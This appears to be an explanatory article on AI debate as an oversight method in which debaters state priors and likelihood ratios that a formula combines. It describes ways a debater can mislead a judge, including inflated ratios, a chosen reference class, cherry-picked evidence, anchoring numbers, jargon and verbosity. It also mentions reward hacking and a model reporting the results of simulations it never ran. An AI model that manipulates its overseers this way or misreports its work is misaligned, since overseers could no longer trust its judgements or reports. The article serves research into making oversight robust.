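# Requiring AI Debaters to State Priors and Likelihood Ratios

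## How a debate with explicit probabilities works

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems on questions the overseer could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Ordinarily, the judge reads the whole debate and makes a single holistic judgement. In a debate with explicit probabilities, the debaters must instead state how probable the claim was before the evidence and how strongly each piece of evidence counts, and a fixed formula combines these numbers into a verdict.

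### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds better, but Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the last statement, without researching every possible destination.

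*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving et al.) presents the hope behind the method as a claim to test: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, and training the systems against each other should push them towards it. A short debate could then settle a very large question, because a debater who knows that the opponent's case is wrong attacks the point where it fails, and the dispute narrows until the judge can decide it unaided. In a first experiment, debaters who revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit raised the accuracy of a weak image classifier from 59.4% to 88.9%.

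Later experiments with arguments in ordinary language have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. On code and logic problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising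 them. Five pairings is a small sample, but the finding about checking is relevant here because a judge can at least check a stated number.

Debate can also be used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues report that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model games the training signal, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They call this the first evidence of the effect, but still consider exploitation of the judge an open problem.

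### Evidence without a false step

Debate suits a chain of reasoning because, if the conclusion is false, some step must be false too, and the opponent can try to point to it. When the evidence is uncertain, there may be no false step. For example, a bank may have to decide whether a payment is fraudulent. One debater argues that the payment came from a device the customer had never used, that it came from an unfamiliar location, and that the amount was unusual. The other replies that hardly any payments are fraudulent. All four statements are true, so a judge who checks each one will find no error. The debaters disagree only about how likely fraud is given all four.

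People who ran debates met this problem early. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) had human debaters argue over physics puzzles before a judge who lacked their expertise. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The team also avoided questions on which a debater could offer only observational evidence, and neither expected nor required debate to work on them. One such question was about how slinkies behave, which videos show clearly but nobody on the team could explain.

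Later that year, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) made the limit explicit. It distinguishes between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from learning and generalising from data. It lists Bayesian updating among its examples of the second kind and places debate with the first. To deal with true claims that have a misleading implication, it adds a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. In the bank example, that is nearly the original question, and the judge still has to weigh the facts by impression, which is prone to errors about probability. Explicit numbers break the weighing into claims that a debater can attack one at a time.

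### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence under discussion, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Both are easier to handle as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o). The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence as the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

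Bayes' rule connects these quantities. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where the bar means "given". Write the same equation for the rival hypothesis, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For several pieces of evidence the ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio n

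Strictly, each likelihood ratio after the first has to be calculated with all the earlier evidence taken as known. Separately estimated ratios can replace these only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of another.

Suppose the bank receives one fraudulent payment for every 1,000 honest ones, so the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 1,000. The new device has a likelihood ratio of 20, the unfamiliar location 5 and the unusual amount 3. Their product is 300, so the posterior odds are 300 / 1,000, or 0.3. The probability of fraud is then 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%, so the payment is still probably honest despite the three suspicious signs.

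Counting payments gives the same answer. Suppose that 60% of fraudulent payments come from a new device, 50% come from an unfamiliar location, and 30% are for an unusual amount. For honest payments, the shares are 3%, 10% and 10%. Out of 1,000 fraudulent payments, 90 will then show all three signs (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). Out of 1,000,000 honest payments, 300 will (1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1). Of the 390 payments that look like this one, 90, or 23%, are fraudulent.

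Logarithms turn the product into a sum. In base 10, the bank's calculation is −3 + 1.30 + 0.70 + 0.48 = −0.52. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) builds a formal model of debate on this sum. In the version with independent evidence, each fact that a debater reveals shifts the judge's log odds by a fixed amount. One debater presents facts that raise the odds, and the other presents facts that lower them. The safe strategy for both is to present their strongest facts first, and the order of speaking doesn't affect the result. The judge will hear only a limited number of facts, and the remaining error comes from those left out. If each side could state one fact about the payment, and the debater defending it had only irrelevant ones, the new device would be the only relevant fact the judge heard. The judge's odds would then be 0.02 (a probability of 2%),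 which is 15 times lower than the odds based on all the evidence.

The judge in this model knows how strongly every fact counts and updates correctly on it. A real judge doesn't know the likelihood ratios and very often doesn't know the prior either, so the numbers have to come from the debaters, who have a stake in the result.

### The protocol step by step

The protocol can use most of the moves in Barnes and colleagues' debate format, in which both debaters argue at the same time, object to parts of each other's case, and then argue about an objection. Here, though, each debater's case is a ledger, a written list of the prior and all the likelihood ratios.

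1. The organisers fix the question and the rival hypotheses. "Fraudulent" needs a definition: does it cover a payment that the customer made herself after a swindler talked her into it? Every ratio compares two hypotheses, so a change in either one changes the whole ledger. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters exploited loose wording by switching to whichever meaning suited them. The puzzles themselves could be ambiguous too, which left even the debaters unsure what was being asked, so Barnes and Christiano let them ask a separate person, who does not see the debate, what the question meant.

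2. Both debaters submit their ledgers in sealed form. Neither can pitch a number just above or below the opponent's, and neither gains from speaking last. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously for a similar reason, since an earlier experiment had found that judges could lean towards the second speaker.

3. The debaters open the ledgers and exchange objections. An objection may concern the size of a number, an item that the other side left out, or two items that count the same fact twice. The debater who owns the entry either concedes the objection, which changes the ledger at once, or challenges it. Entries on which the ledgers agree stand without a ruling. That is safe if at least one debater is honest, as the judges in the physics debates had instructions to assume. It does nothing about a mistake that both debaters share.

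4. The judge settles each entry that is still in dispute, if necessary after a short debate on that entry alone. "What share of honest payments come from a new device?" is a much narrower question than "Is this payment fraudulent?", and the bank may have records that answer it. Here the protocol has to depart from its model. Barnes and colleagues let the entire debate turn on a single challenged objection, which is enough to name a winner. It is not enough to compute a posterior, because the formula needs a value for every entry.

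5. The formula computes the posterior. This is mechanical combination: nobody adjusts the result at the end because it looks too high or too low. The organisers then pay out the reward, and when the answers are probabilities they need a scoring rule for this, not just a winner.

### Who supplies the numbers, and what the judge decides

The fourth step varies most. Suppose the debater arguing for fraud inflates the ratio for the unusual amount from 3 to 12, and the opponent cuts the ratio for the new device from 20 to 4. Each debater's ledger then contains one wrong entry.

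| Entry | Ledger for fraud | Ledger against fraud | Correct ruling on each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| New device | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar location | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual amount | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Posterior odds | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Probability of fraud | 55% | 6% | 23% |

In the simplest variant, the judge picks one whole ledger. This requires only one decision and gives the debaters some reason for restraint, since one absurd entry can lead the judge to reject an otherwise sound ledger. But the judge can only choose between 55% and 6%, and both are wrong. Worse, choosing between two complete ledgers is a holistic judgement. A judge who tends to neglect the prior, for example, may prefer the ledger whose total feels right.

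A judge who rules on each entry can reach 23%. This takes more of the judge's time, and it makes exaggeration less risky, because a debater who loses on one entry keeps all the others. If the judge tends to settle midway between the two debaters' figures, a debater gains by exaggerating. Small concessions by the judge also multiply. If the judge accepts each of the three ratios at one and a half times its proper size, the posterior odds are 3.4 times too high and the 23% becomes 50%, even though no single ruling looks like a serious error.

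In the third variant, one debater supplies the structure and the other supplies the numbers. In the bank example, one debater would list the device, the location and the amount, and the other would have to assign them the values 20, 5 and 3. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) develops this idea for claims that break down into sub-claims. The debater who chooses the items can't also choose their weights, but can still split one fact into several items.

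In a related design, one debater states all the probabilities and the other can only dispute them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which the first debater reports the conditional probability of each next step in a long computation that involves chance. The opponent may halt the debate at any one of these reports. The verifier then checks that number using an oracle, a source of answers that it can query, and the debater who was right about the number wins. The verifier therefore needs only one check to decide the debate. A bank could sample its own records in much the same way, but there may be nothing to sample for a question about a one-off event.

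### What the formula takes as given

The multiplication is exact, so any error in the 23% must come from the priors and likelihood ratios the debaters state. A debater can mislead the judge by distorting these inputs.

The prior depends on a reference class, the group of similar cases used to set the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 may be right for all payments. But if the debater arguing for fraud persuades the judge to start from first-time transfers abroad, where the odds are 1 to 100, the same three signs give posterior odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratios also affect the result proportionally, so if any one of them is four times too high, the posterior odds are four times too high.

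Conditional independence is easy to overlook because the ledger has no line for it. The three ratios could each be accurate on their own, but their product would still be wrong if the signs were not conditionally independent. For example, a customer who loses her phone on a trip and buys another will trigger both the device and location signs. If the location adds nothing once the device is known, its ratio should be 1, and the probability of fraud drops from 23% to 6%.

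The formula's result also depends on which items are on the list. Kovařík and Carey note that their judge treats the arguments as if nobody had selected them strategically. A debater who searches a hundred features of a payment and reports only the three odd ones can therefore skew the result without lying about any of them. If the claim consists of several steps, the debaters may use a probability tree instead of a flat list, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. The result then also depends on which steps the tree contains and where it branches.

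### The experiments so far

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that tests the full protocol, in which AI debaters state priors and likelihood ratios and contest the entries, and a formula then calculates the result. The searches could have missed a trial published only elsewhere. The evidence so far comes from experiments on parts of the protocol.

The closest test of the ledger did not involve a debate. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast uncertain quantities and events. The prior came from historical data or from the model's background knowledge, before it saw any evidence. The model then read each item of evidence in isolation and described how it bore on the possible outcomes, mostly in verbal grades of support that a fixed scheme converted into likelihoods. A formula combined these with the prior. Given the same evidence, this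 method beat the same model reading everything at once on most measures of accuracy and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies). This is good evidence for having the model weigh each item separately and leaving the combination to a formula. The experiment reveals little about manipulation, since no one in it stood to gain from a wrong number.

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) used AI debaters and added up their arguments in log odds. But a separate module, rather than the debaters, scored the strength of each argument between 0 and 1. Even at the highest setting in the main tests, an argument could at most double the odds, far short of a likelihood ratio of 20. The system was built to simulate how people change their opinions, so it didn't need to reach correct conclusions.

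*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) comes closer to a debate with a correct answer and a dishonest participant. Three models propose, challenge and concede answers, and Bayes' rule combines their moves into a probability. The weights reflect each model's reliability on earlier questions with known answers, not the strength of its evidence, and the method ignores the models' stated confidence. Shuffling the stated confidences across 4,500 deliberations changed no results. A model that is wrong more often than chance gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer. About 25 questions with known answers are enough to fit the weights, but a model that behaves well on those questions and later turns hostile keeps its good weight until someone refits the weights.

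## Which judging errors the arithmetic removes

The formula only combines the numbers, so it can remove only the errors that the judge would make in combining them. Base-rate neglect is mainly an error of this kind, so the formula deals with it directly. The conjunction effect produces a contradiction between two stated probabilities, which a simple check can detect. Anchoring distorts the numbers entered into the formula, so the result is distorted too.

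### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by its particulars and give too little weight to how common such cases are. In the classic experiment, from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that the set contained 70 engineers and the other that it contained 30. On average, the first group put the probability that a sketch described an engineer at 55%, and the second group put it at 50%.

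Under Bayes' rule, the two groups' answers should have differed much more. Both groups read the same sketches, so the likelihood ratio was the same for both. Only the prior odds differed, at 70/30 for the first group and 30/70 for the second, a factor of 5.4. If the second group was right to answer 50% (odds of 1), the first should have answered about 84% (odds of 5.4). One sketch contained nothing relevant to the person's profession, and both groups still answered about 50%, as though the prior odds had been even.

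A judge who does this in the bank example multiplies the three likelihood ratios, gets 300, and takes the odds of fraud to be 300 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. The ledger gives 23%. The debater arguing for fraud can cause this error without lying, by keeping the judge's attention on the device, the location and the amount. The opponent can reply that fraud is rare, but the judge may still make little use of that fact, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did with the proportions they knew. In a ledger the prior is the first entry, and the formula multiplies by it whether or not the judge finds it persuasive, so a debater who wants to remove its effect has to dispute it openly.

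A simpler remedy may be to give the judge natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages, such as "Of 390 payments that look like this one, 90 are fraudulent." *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites evidence that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in both people and language models. A judge who sees the counts might get much of the benefit of the arithmetic without using a formula to decide the verdict.

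How much an AI judge needs the formula depends on the model. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models labelled examples and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With reasoning switched on, several frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors when the cases had at most one feature. Errors appeared when the cases had three or five features, mostly in the probabilities. Some may have arisen because the models assumed a different link between features and outcome from the one built into the test.

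Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, removed that ambiguity by inventing worlds of fictional proteins and giving the models the prior and every distribution needed to calculate the posterior. Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from the correct answer after a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close, and their remaining errors were mostly numerical slips. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it had a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and gave answers close to those from the researchers' own simulation.

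A strong reasoning model with four entries therefore gains little from the formula. But debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, and a real ledger may have many more entries. The judge must also turn the posterior probability into a decision. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked only for the best action under stated costs. With medium reasoning, its choices were reliably consistent with the probabilities, but without reasoning they were consistent only 87% to 90% of the time. If the organisers fix the decision rule in advance, the formula can do this step too.

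### The conjunction effect

The conjunction effect occurs when people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) contains the best-known case. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more probable. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such experiments, shows that no Bayesian model can produce the effect. If a set of probabilities shows it, a reader can therefore tell that at least one number is wrong without knowing anything about the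 subject.

A debater can exploit the effect by adding detail. Suppose a gang commits one in ten of the frauds against the bank and always uses a new phone. The debater describes how the gang steals card details, buys a phone and spends the money abroad before the customer notices. The story fits the evidence so well that a judge who had put the probability of fraud at 23% may put the probability that the gang was involved at 35%.

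A coherence check catches this: when one claim implies another, a program tests whether the first is rated no more probable than the second. The judge's figures fail because any payment by the gang is fraudulent, yet the judge rated the gang's responsibility as more probable than fraud. The figures also expose the judge to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The judge would pay 35 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the gang is responsible, and would sell for 23 cents a ticket worth a dollar if the payment is fraudulent. Together, these bets lose $1.12 if another fraudster is responsible and 12 cents otherwise.

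The check doesn't show which number to change. Lowering the gang's probability would remove the contradiction, but so would raising the probability of fraud to 35%, which would suit the debater who told the story. It is better to calculate the narrower claim's probability from the broader one's. Of the 90 fraudulent payments that show all three signs, 15 are the gang's, so the gang's probability is one sixth of 23%, or about 4%.

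The check misses one version of the trick. For the gang's payments, the likelihood ratio of a new device is 33 (100% divided by 3%), compared with 20 for fraud in general. A debater who has spent the whole debate on the gang may persuade the judge to enter 33 while leaving the prior at 1 to 1,000, which gives a result of 33%. But the prior odds for a payment by the gang are 1 to 10,000, so the ledger combines the ratio for one hypothesis with the prior for another. The opponent has to notice the switch, because no two entries contradict each other.

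An AI judge's consistency depends heavily on whether it sees related questions together. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models' answers to forecasting questions followed three rules, one of which was that a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violations fell to 10% and Gemma 4's to a single scenario out of 30. The debate protocol settles each disputed entry in its own short debate, which resembles the separate chats, so the consistency check has to run after all the rulings are in.

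A judge that passes the textbook test may still fail when the wording changes, so relying on it isn't safe either. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model named Jev on a question like the one about Linda, 500 times in the original wording and 500 times in an edited version. Jev was right every time with the original and wrong every time with the edited version. One plausible explanation is that the famous puzzle was in the model's training data. A program that compares two stated numbers gives the same result for the same two numbers, however the question is worded.

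### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

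Explicit probabilities could make anchoring worse, because a ledger requires a number for every entry and the debaters who choose the numbers have a stake in the result. An ordinary debate may contain few numbers to act as anchors. Suppose the debater arguing for fraud enters a likelihood ratio of 12 for the unusual amount, and an honest opponent enters the correct figure, 3. If the judge settles on 6, the probability of fraud rises from 23% to 38%. The opponent could have cancelled the pull by entering 0.75, because 3 is four times 0.75 and a quarter of 12, so even an honest debater would have a reason to exaggerate.

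Sealed submission, the protocol's second step, only partly prevents anchoring. It stops either debater from framing the discussion or influencing the opponent's estimate by naming a figure first, but the judge still sees both figures before ruling. In a stricter version, the judge would write down an estimate for each entry before opening either ledger. A judge who knows little about payments may guess badly and then anchor on that guess, but at least nobody with an interest in the outcome chose it. The debaters could also show the bank's records before stating their figures.

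AI judges can drift towards an opinion even when it contains no number. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six language models how probable various outcomes were, then asked again after adding that the user believed the outcome would occur. The estimates rose for all six. If the reported changes are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds grew by a factor of about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. When the opinion came from a named third person, the effect was weaker for most of the models and sometimes absent. A debater is more like the third person than like the user, so it may help to label every figure as a debater's claim.

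### Manipulated debates about detective stories

The most direct evidence that rhetoric can sway the judge of an AI debate comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the study, language models debated which of two suspects, the culprit or an innocent person, was guilty in each of four detective stories with known solutions. Each side presented the facts that favoured it, argued its case, then replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence but were told not to invent any.

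Each of the four stories had one plain debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four manipulations, leaving the other side's words unchanged. They made two versions of each manipulation for each side, which gave 68 debates (4 plain and 64 manipulated). After exclusions, 369 people had each judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

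Taken together, the manipulations shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift in its favour (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening reason | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
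| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in technical or legal language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a further reason and more supporting detail | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, because far fewer people judged each one. The four estimates are also too close together to rank. The study is good evidence that these manipulations work when considered together, but weak evidence about any one of them.

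The average attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect than 8.6 points, because the researchers filtered the debates before the study. Six language models judged every candidate, and the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They regenerated those that failed. A debater trained to win goes through a similar selection, though, because training rewards whatever moves the judge.

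Liu and colleagues did not test base-rate neglect or the conjunction effect. Their anchoring manipulation also differs from the wheel of fortune, since the anchor was a reason and not a number. In the ledger, the order in which ratios are multiplied doesn't change the result, and each item counts once however often a debater returns to it. This protects against a favourite opening reason, provided the judge rates the items separately, but not against an opening number. Jargon and fallacies no longer influence the verdict directly, but either could still lead the judge to accept a ratio that is too high.

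Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser opening in two stories and the rival's accuser in the other two. The gap may therefore partly reflect how hard the stories were, which makes it weaker evidence for sealed submission. Sealing the ledgers would also remove only the advantage of speaking first, because the judge would still read one ledger before the other.

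Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Those who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may simply have been better judges, but the result fits the idea that paying attention to specific items of evidence helps.

### When the judge disagrees with its own numbers

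A judge can settle on every prior and likelihood ratio and still find the answer from Bayes' rule hard to believe. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji's *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (2019) measured how well people's conclusions fit their own numbers. Participants considered a man and a woman who worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated the probability that each was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that the man (or, for other participants, the woman) had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, which let the researchers apply Bayes' rule to their estimates.

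In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) reanalysed the answers of 294 of these participants. When the man had performed surgery, the median stated posterior was 95%, and the median implied by participants' own numbers was also about 95%. When the woman had, the figures were 90% and 88%. These participants showed far less base-rate neglect than Kahneman and Tversky found. One possible reason is that they always had to state a prior before seeing the evidence, as debaters do in a ledger.

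The same people might not accept that reasoning from somebody else. In another 2019 experiment, participants heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then gave very low ratings for fairness, accuracy and intelligence to a "Person X" who said the man was more likely to be one. In a further experiment, 348 people first estimated probabilities about a pilot and a flight attendant, then rated Person X below the midpoint of the scale. Cao and colleagues called this Bayesian hypocrisy.

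Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. The models condemned Person X more harshly than people did, and Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness every time. But the charge of hypocrisy is harder to sustain against the models than against people. When asked what share of nurses perform surgery, Claude answered exactly 0% in all 420 responses and GPT-4o did so in 99.3%, while only about 35% of the human participants gave that answer. If no nurse performs surgery, anyone who has performed it is the doctor, man or woman, and Person X is wrong.

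The zeros imply a posterior of 100%, yet GPT-4o's median stated posterior was 95%. This five-point gap is much larger in a ledger, because a likelihood of zero under the rival hypothesis makes the ratio infinite, and no prior or later evidence can then change the result. For a male surgeon, GPT-4o's stated 95% would fit its other numbers if about 5% of nurses performed surgery. The mistake is more likely in the entry than in the stated posterior, because a zero excludes possibilities such as an incorrect report of the surgery. A protocol could refuse entries of exactly 0% or 100%.

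Larger gaps are common on less artificial questions. Atwell and colleagues asked models for priors, likelihoods and posteriors about how negotiations would end, whether actions were moral, and what different cultures find acceptable. The stated posterior typically differed from the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods by 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. These gaps don't show whether the prior and likelihoods or the stated posterior should change.

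Disagreement between the judge's overall view and the arithmetic is informative only if the judge forms that view independently. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its stated posteriors were 100%, in line with the zeros. When it gave the posterior first, the median was 95%. Stating the likelihoods first apparently pulled the posterior towards the value they implied. Organisers who want to use the judge's impression as a check should therefore record it before the judge rules on the ledger.

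They can then ask how large the disagreement is in odds. Suppose the judge accepts every entry in the bank's ledger, which gives odds of 0.3, but believes the probability of fraud is 90%, or odds of 9. The missing factor is 30, and the judge or the debater who benefits has to say where it comes from. Perhaps nobody listed the fact that the account receiving the money was opened that morning. That fact can go into the ledger, and the opponent can dispute both the fact and its ratio. If nobody can name a source, the formula's result stands. If the judge's figure is 99.7%, the missing factor is about 1,000, which matches the size of the prior that the judge has ignored.

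Sometimes the objection is about fairness rather than probability. Many of those who condemned Person X may have thought it unfair to judge a surgeon by sex, whatever the statistics. A bank might refuse to count a customer's nationality as evidence of fraud even if the likelihood ratio were accurate. The organisers need to decide what evidence to exclude before the debate, because if a judge quietly lowers the final figure for fairness, the debaters have nothing specific to dispute.

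If the judge's probability is lower than the calculated one, there may be a flaw in how the entries fit together. If the judge thinks the probability of fraud is only 6%, for example, the missing factor is one fifth. That factor need not come from a new fact about the payment. As with the customer who replaced her lost phone, the judge may have noticed that the device and the location are really one sign.

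## Multiplying stated ratios compared with judging the whole

A judge's overall impression can conflict with the result of multiplying separate ratios. In the 1960s, psychologists began testing with people which of the two is usually closer to the truth, and in 2026 several groups ran similar comparisons with language models. Multiplying the ratios usually did better, but the advantage was smaller than the early figures suggest, and much of it came from a good prior and from removing duplicate evidence.

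### Edwards's system

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, designed the Probabilistic Information Processing system (PIP) for military commands that had to interpret a stream of ambiguous reports. Experts would estimate a likelihood ratio for each report, and a computer would multiply the ratios. Edwards left the estimates to people because no calculation could supply them. For example, nobody has statistics on how often Russia launches 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days when it plans to attack within the hour. An experienced commander could overrule a clearly absurd result, though Edwards hoped this would rarely happen.

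Edwards built the system to correct conservatism, the tendency to change one's mind less than the evidence warrants. In a demonstration described in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), participants saw poker chips drawn at random from a bag that was either mostly blue or mostly red, and estimated the probability that it was mostly blue. Even when blue chips had outnumbered red by 25, which made the correct answer more than 99.99%, they said 80% to 90%. This is the opposite of base-rate neglect, in which the evidence moves people too far. A method that produces more extreme conclusions will therefore correct conservatism, but its conclusions aren't always more accurate.

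The team first tried to estimate how probable each report was under each hypothesis, and found this impossible. One invented report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Specifying candied edelweiss would make the report less probable under each hypothesis, although the type of flower is irrelevant to war. The extra detail lowers both probabilities in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. For the same reason, a judge using a debate ledger can rule on a ratio without deciding how much detail belongs in the description of the evidence.

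### The four-system experiment

The main experiment was set in an imaginary 1975. The hypotheses were peace, four specific wars and "some other major conflict". Edwards used a difficult exam on this invented world to select students, and 34 completed the experiment. Each student worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, which came from missile-warning radar, satellites or intelligence sources. After every report, the student made five judgements, each comparing one of the possible conflicts with peace. All scenarios started at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

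Each student worked alone in one of four systems. In PIP, they stated likelihood ratios and the computer multiplied them. In the other three, they combined the reports in their heads and stated running odds, a running probability, or a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay out if the war broke out. Edwards intended the insurance version to resemble the way commanders already worked.

The systems largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed. PIP's final odds correlated with those of the other systems at 0.86 to 0.90. But the systems differed in how far the odds moved. Edwards plotted each system's final log odds against PIP's and fitted a straight line. The table gives the slope of each line and the odds of war it predicts for two of PIP's results.

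| What the students stated | Slope against PIP | Odds when PIP gives 99 to 1 for war | Odds when PIP gives 99 to 1 for peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running odds | 0.422 | 4.0 to 1 for war | 11.9 to 1 for peace |
| Running probability | 0.388 | 4.6 to 1 for war | 7.7 to 1 for peace |
| Insurance price | 0.273 | 1.9 to 1 for war | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

Edwards defined PIP's advantage in "efficiency" as the percentage by which another system's slope would have to rise to reach 1. By this measure, PIP's advantage was 137% over running odds, 158% over running probabilities and 266% over insurance prices. The last figure makes PIP about 3.7 times as efficient, but Edwards gives higher figures elsewhere. He puts the same advantage close to 400% in the discussion, and calls PIP four times as efficient as current practice in the abstract and five times as efficient in the introduction.

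Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, summarised the result as odds of 99 to 1 for PIP and 4.5 to 1 (close to the 4.6 in the table) for the next best system. But the 99 to 1 seems to be an extrapolation, because it comes from the fitted lines and the graphs of actual results have no marks beyond 10 to 1 in favour of war.

### Why efficiency is not accuracy

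The experiment could not measure accuracy because the researchers had invented the reports, so nobody knew how probable each one really was under each hypothesis. Edwards decided against treating the hypothesis that a scenario's writer had in mind as correct, because that would favour whoever shared the writer's opinions. All four systems agreed on the direction, so he counted the one that moved furthest on the same evidence as the most efficient. By that measure, a student who squared every likelihood ratio would double the system's efficiency without knowing anything more about the world.

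The difference came from a small number of reports. About 90% of the ratios in PIP were within 10% of 1, meaning that the report hardly mattered. But students in PIP gave a ratio stronger than 2 to 1 an average of about 105 times each, out of 5,400 judgements. In the other systems, the students' changes of opinion implied a ratio that strong only 10 to 16 times. People who kept a running total seem to have barely changed their opinions in response to moderately strong evidence.

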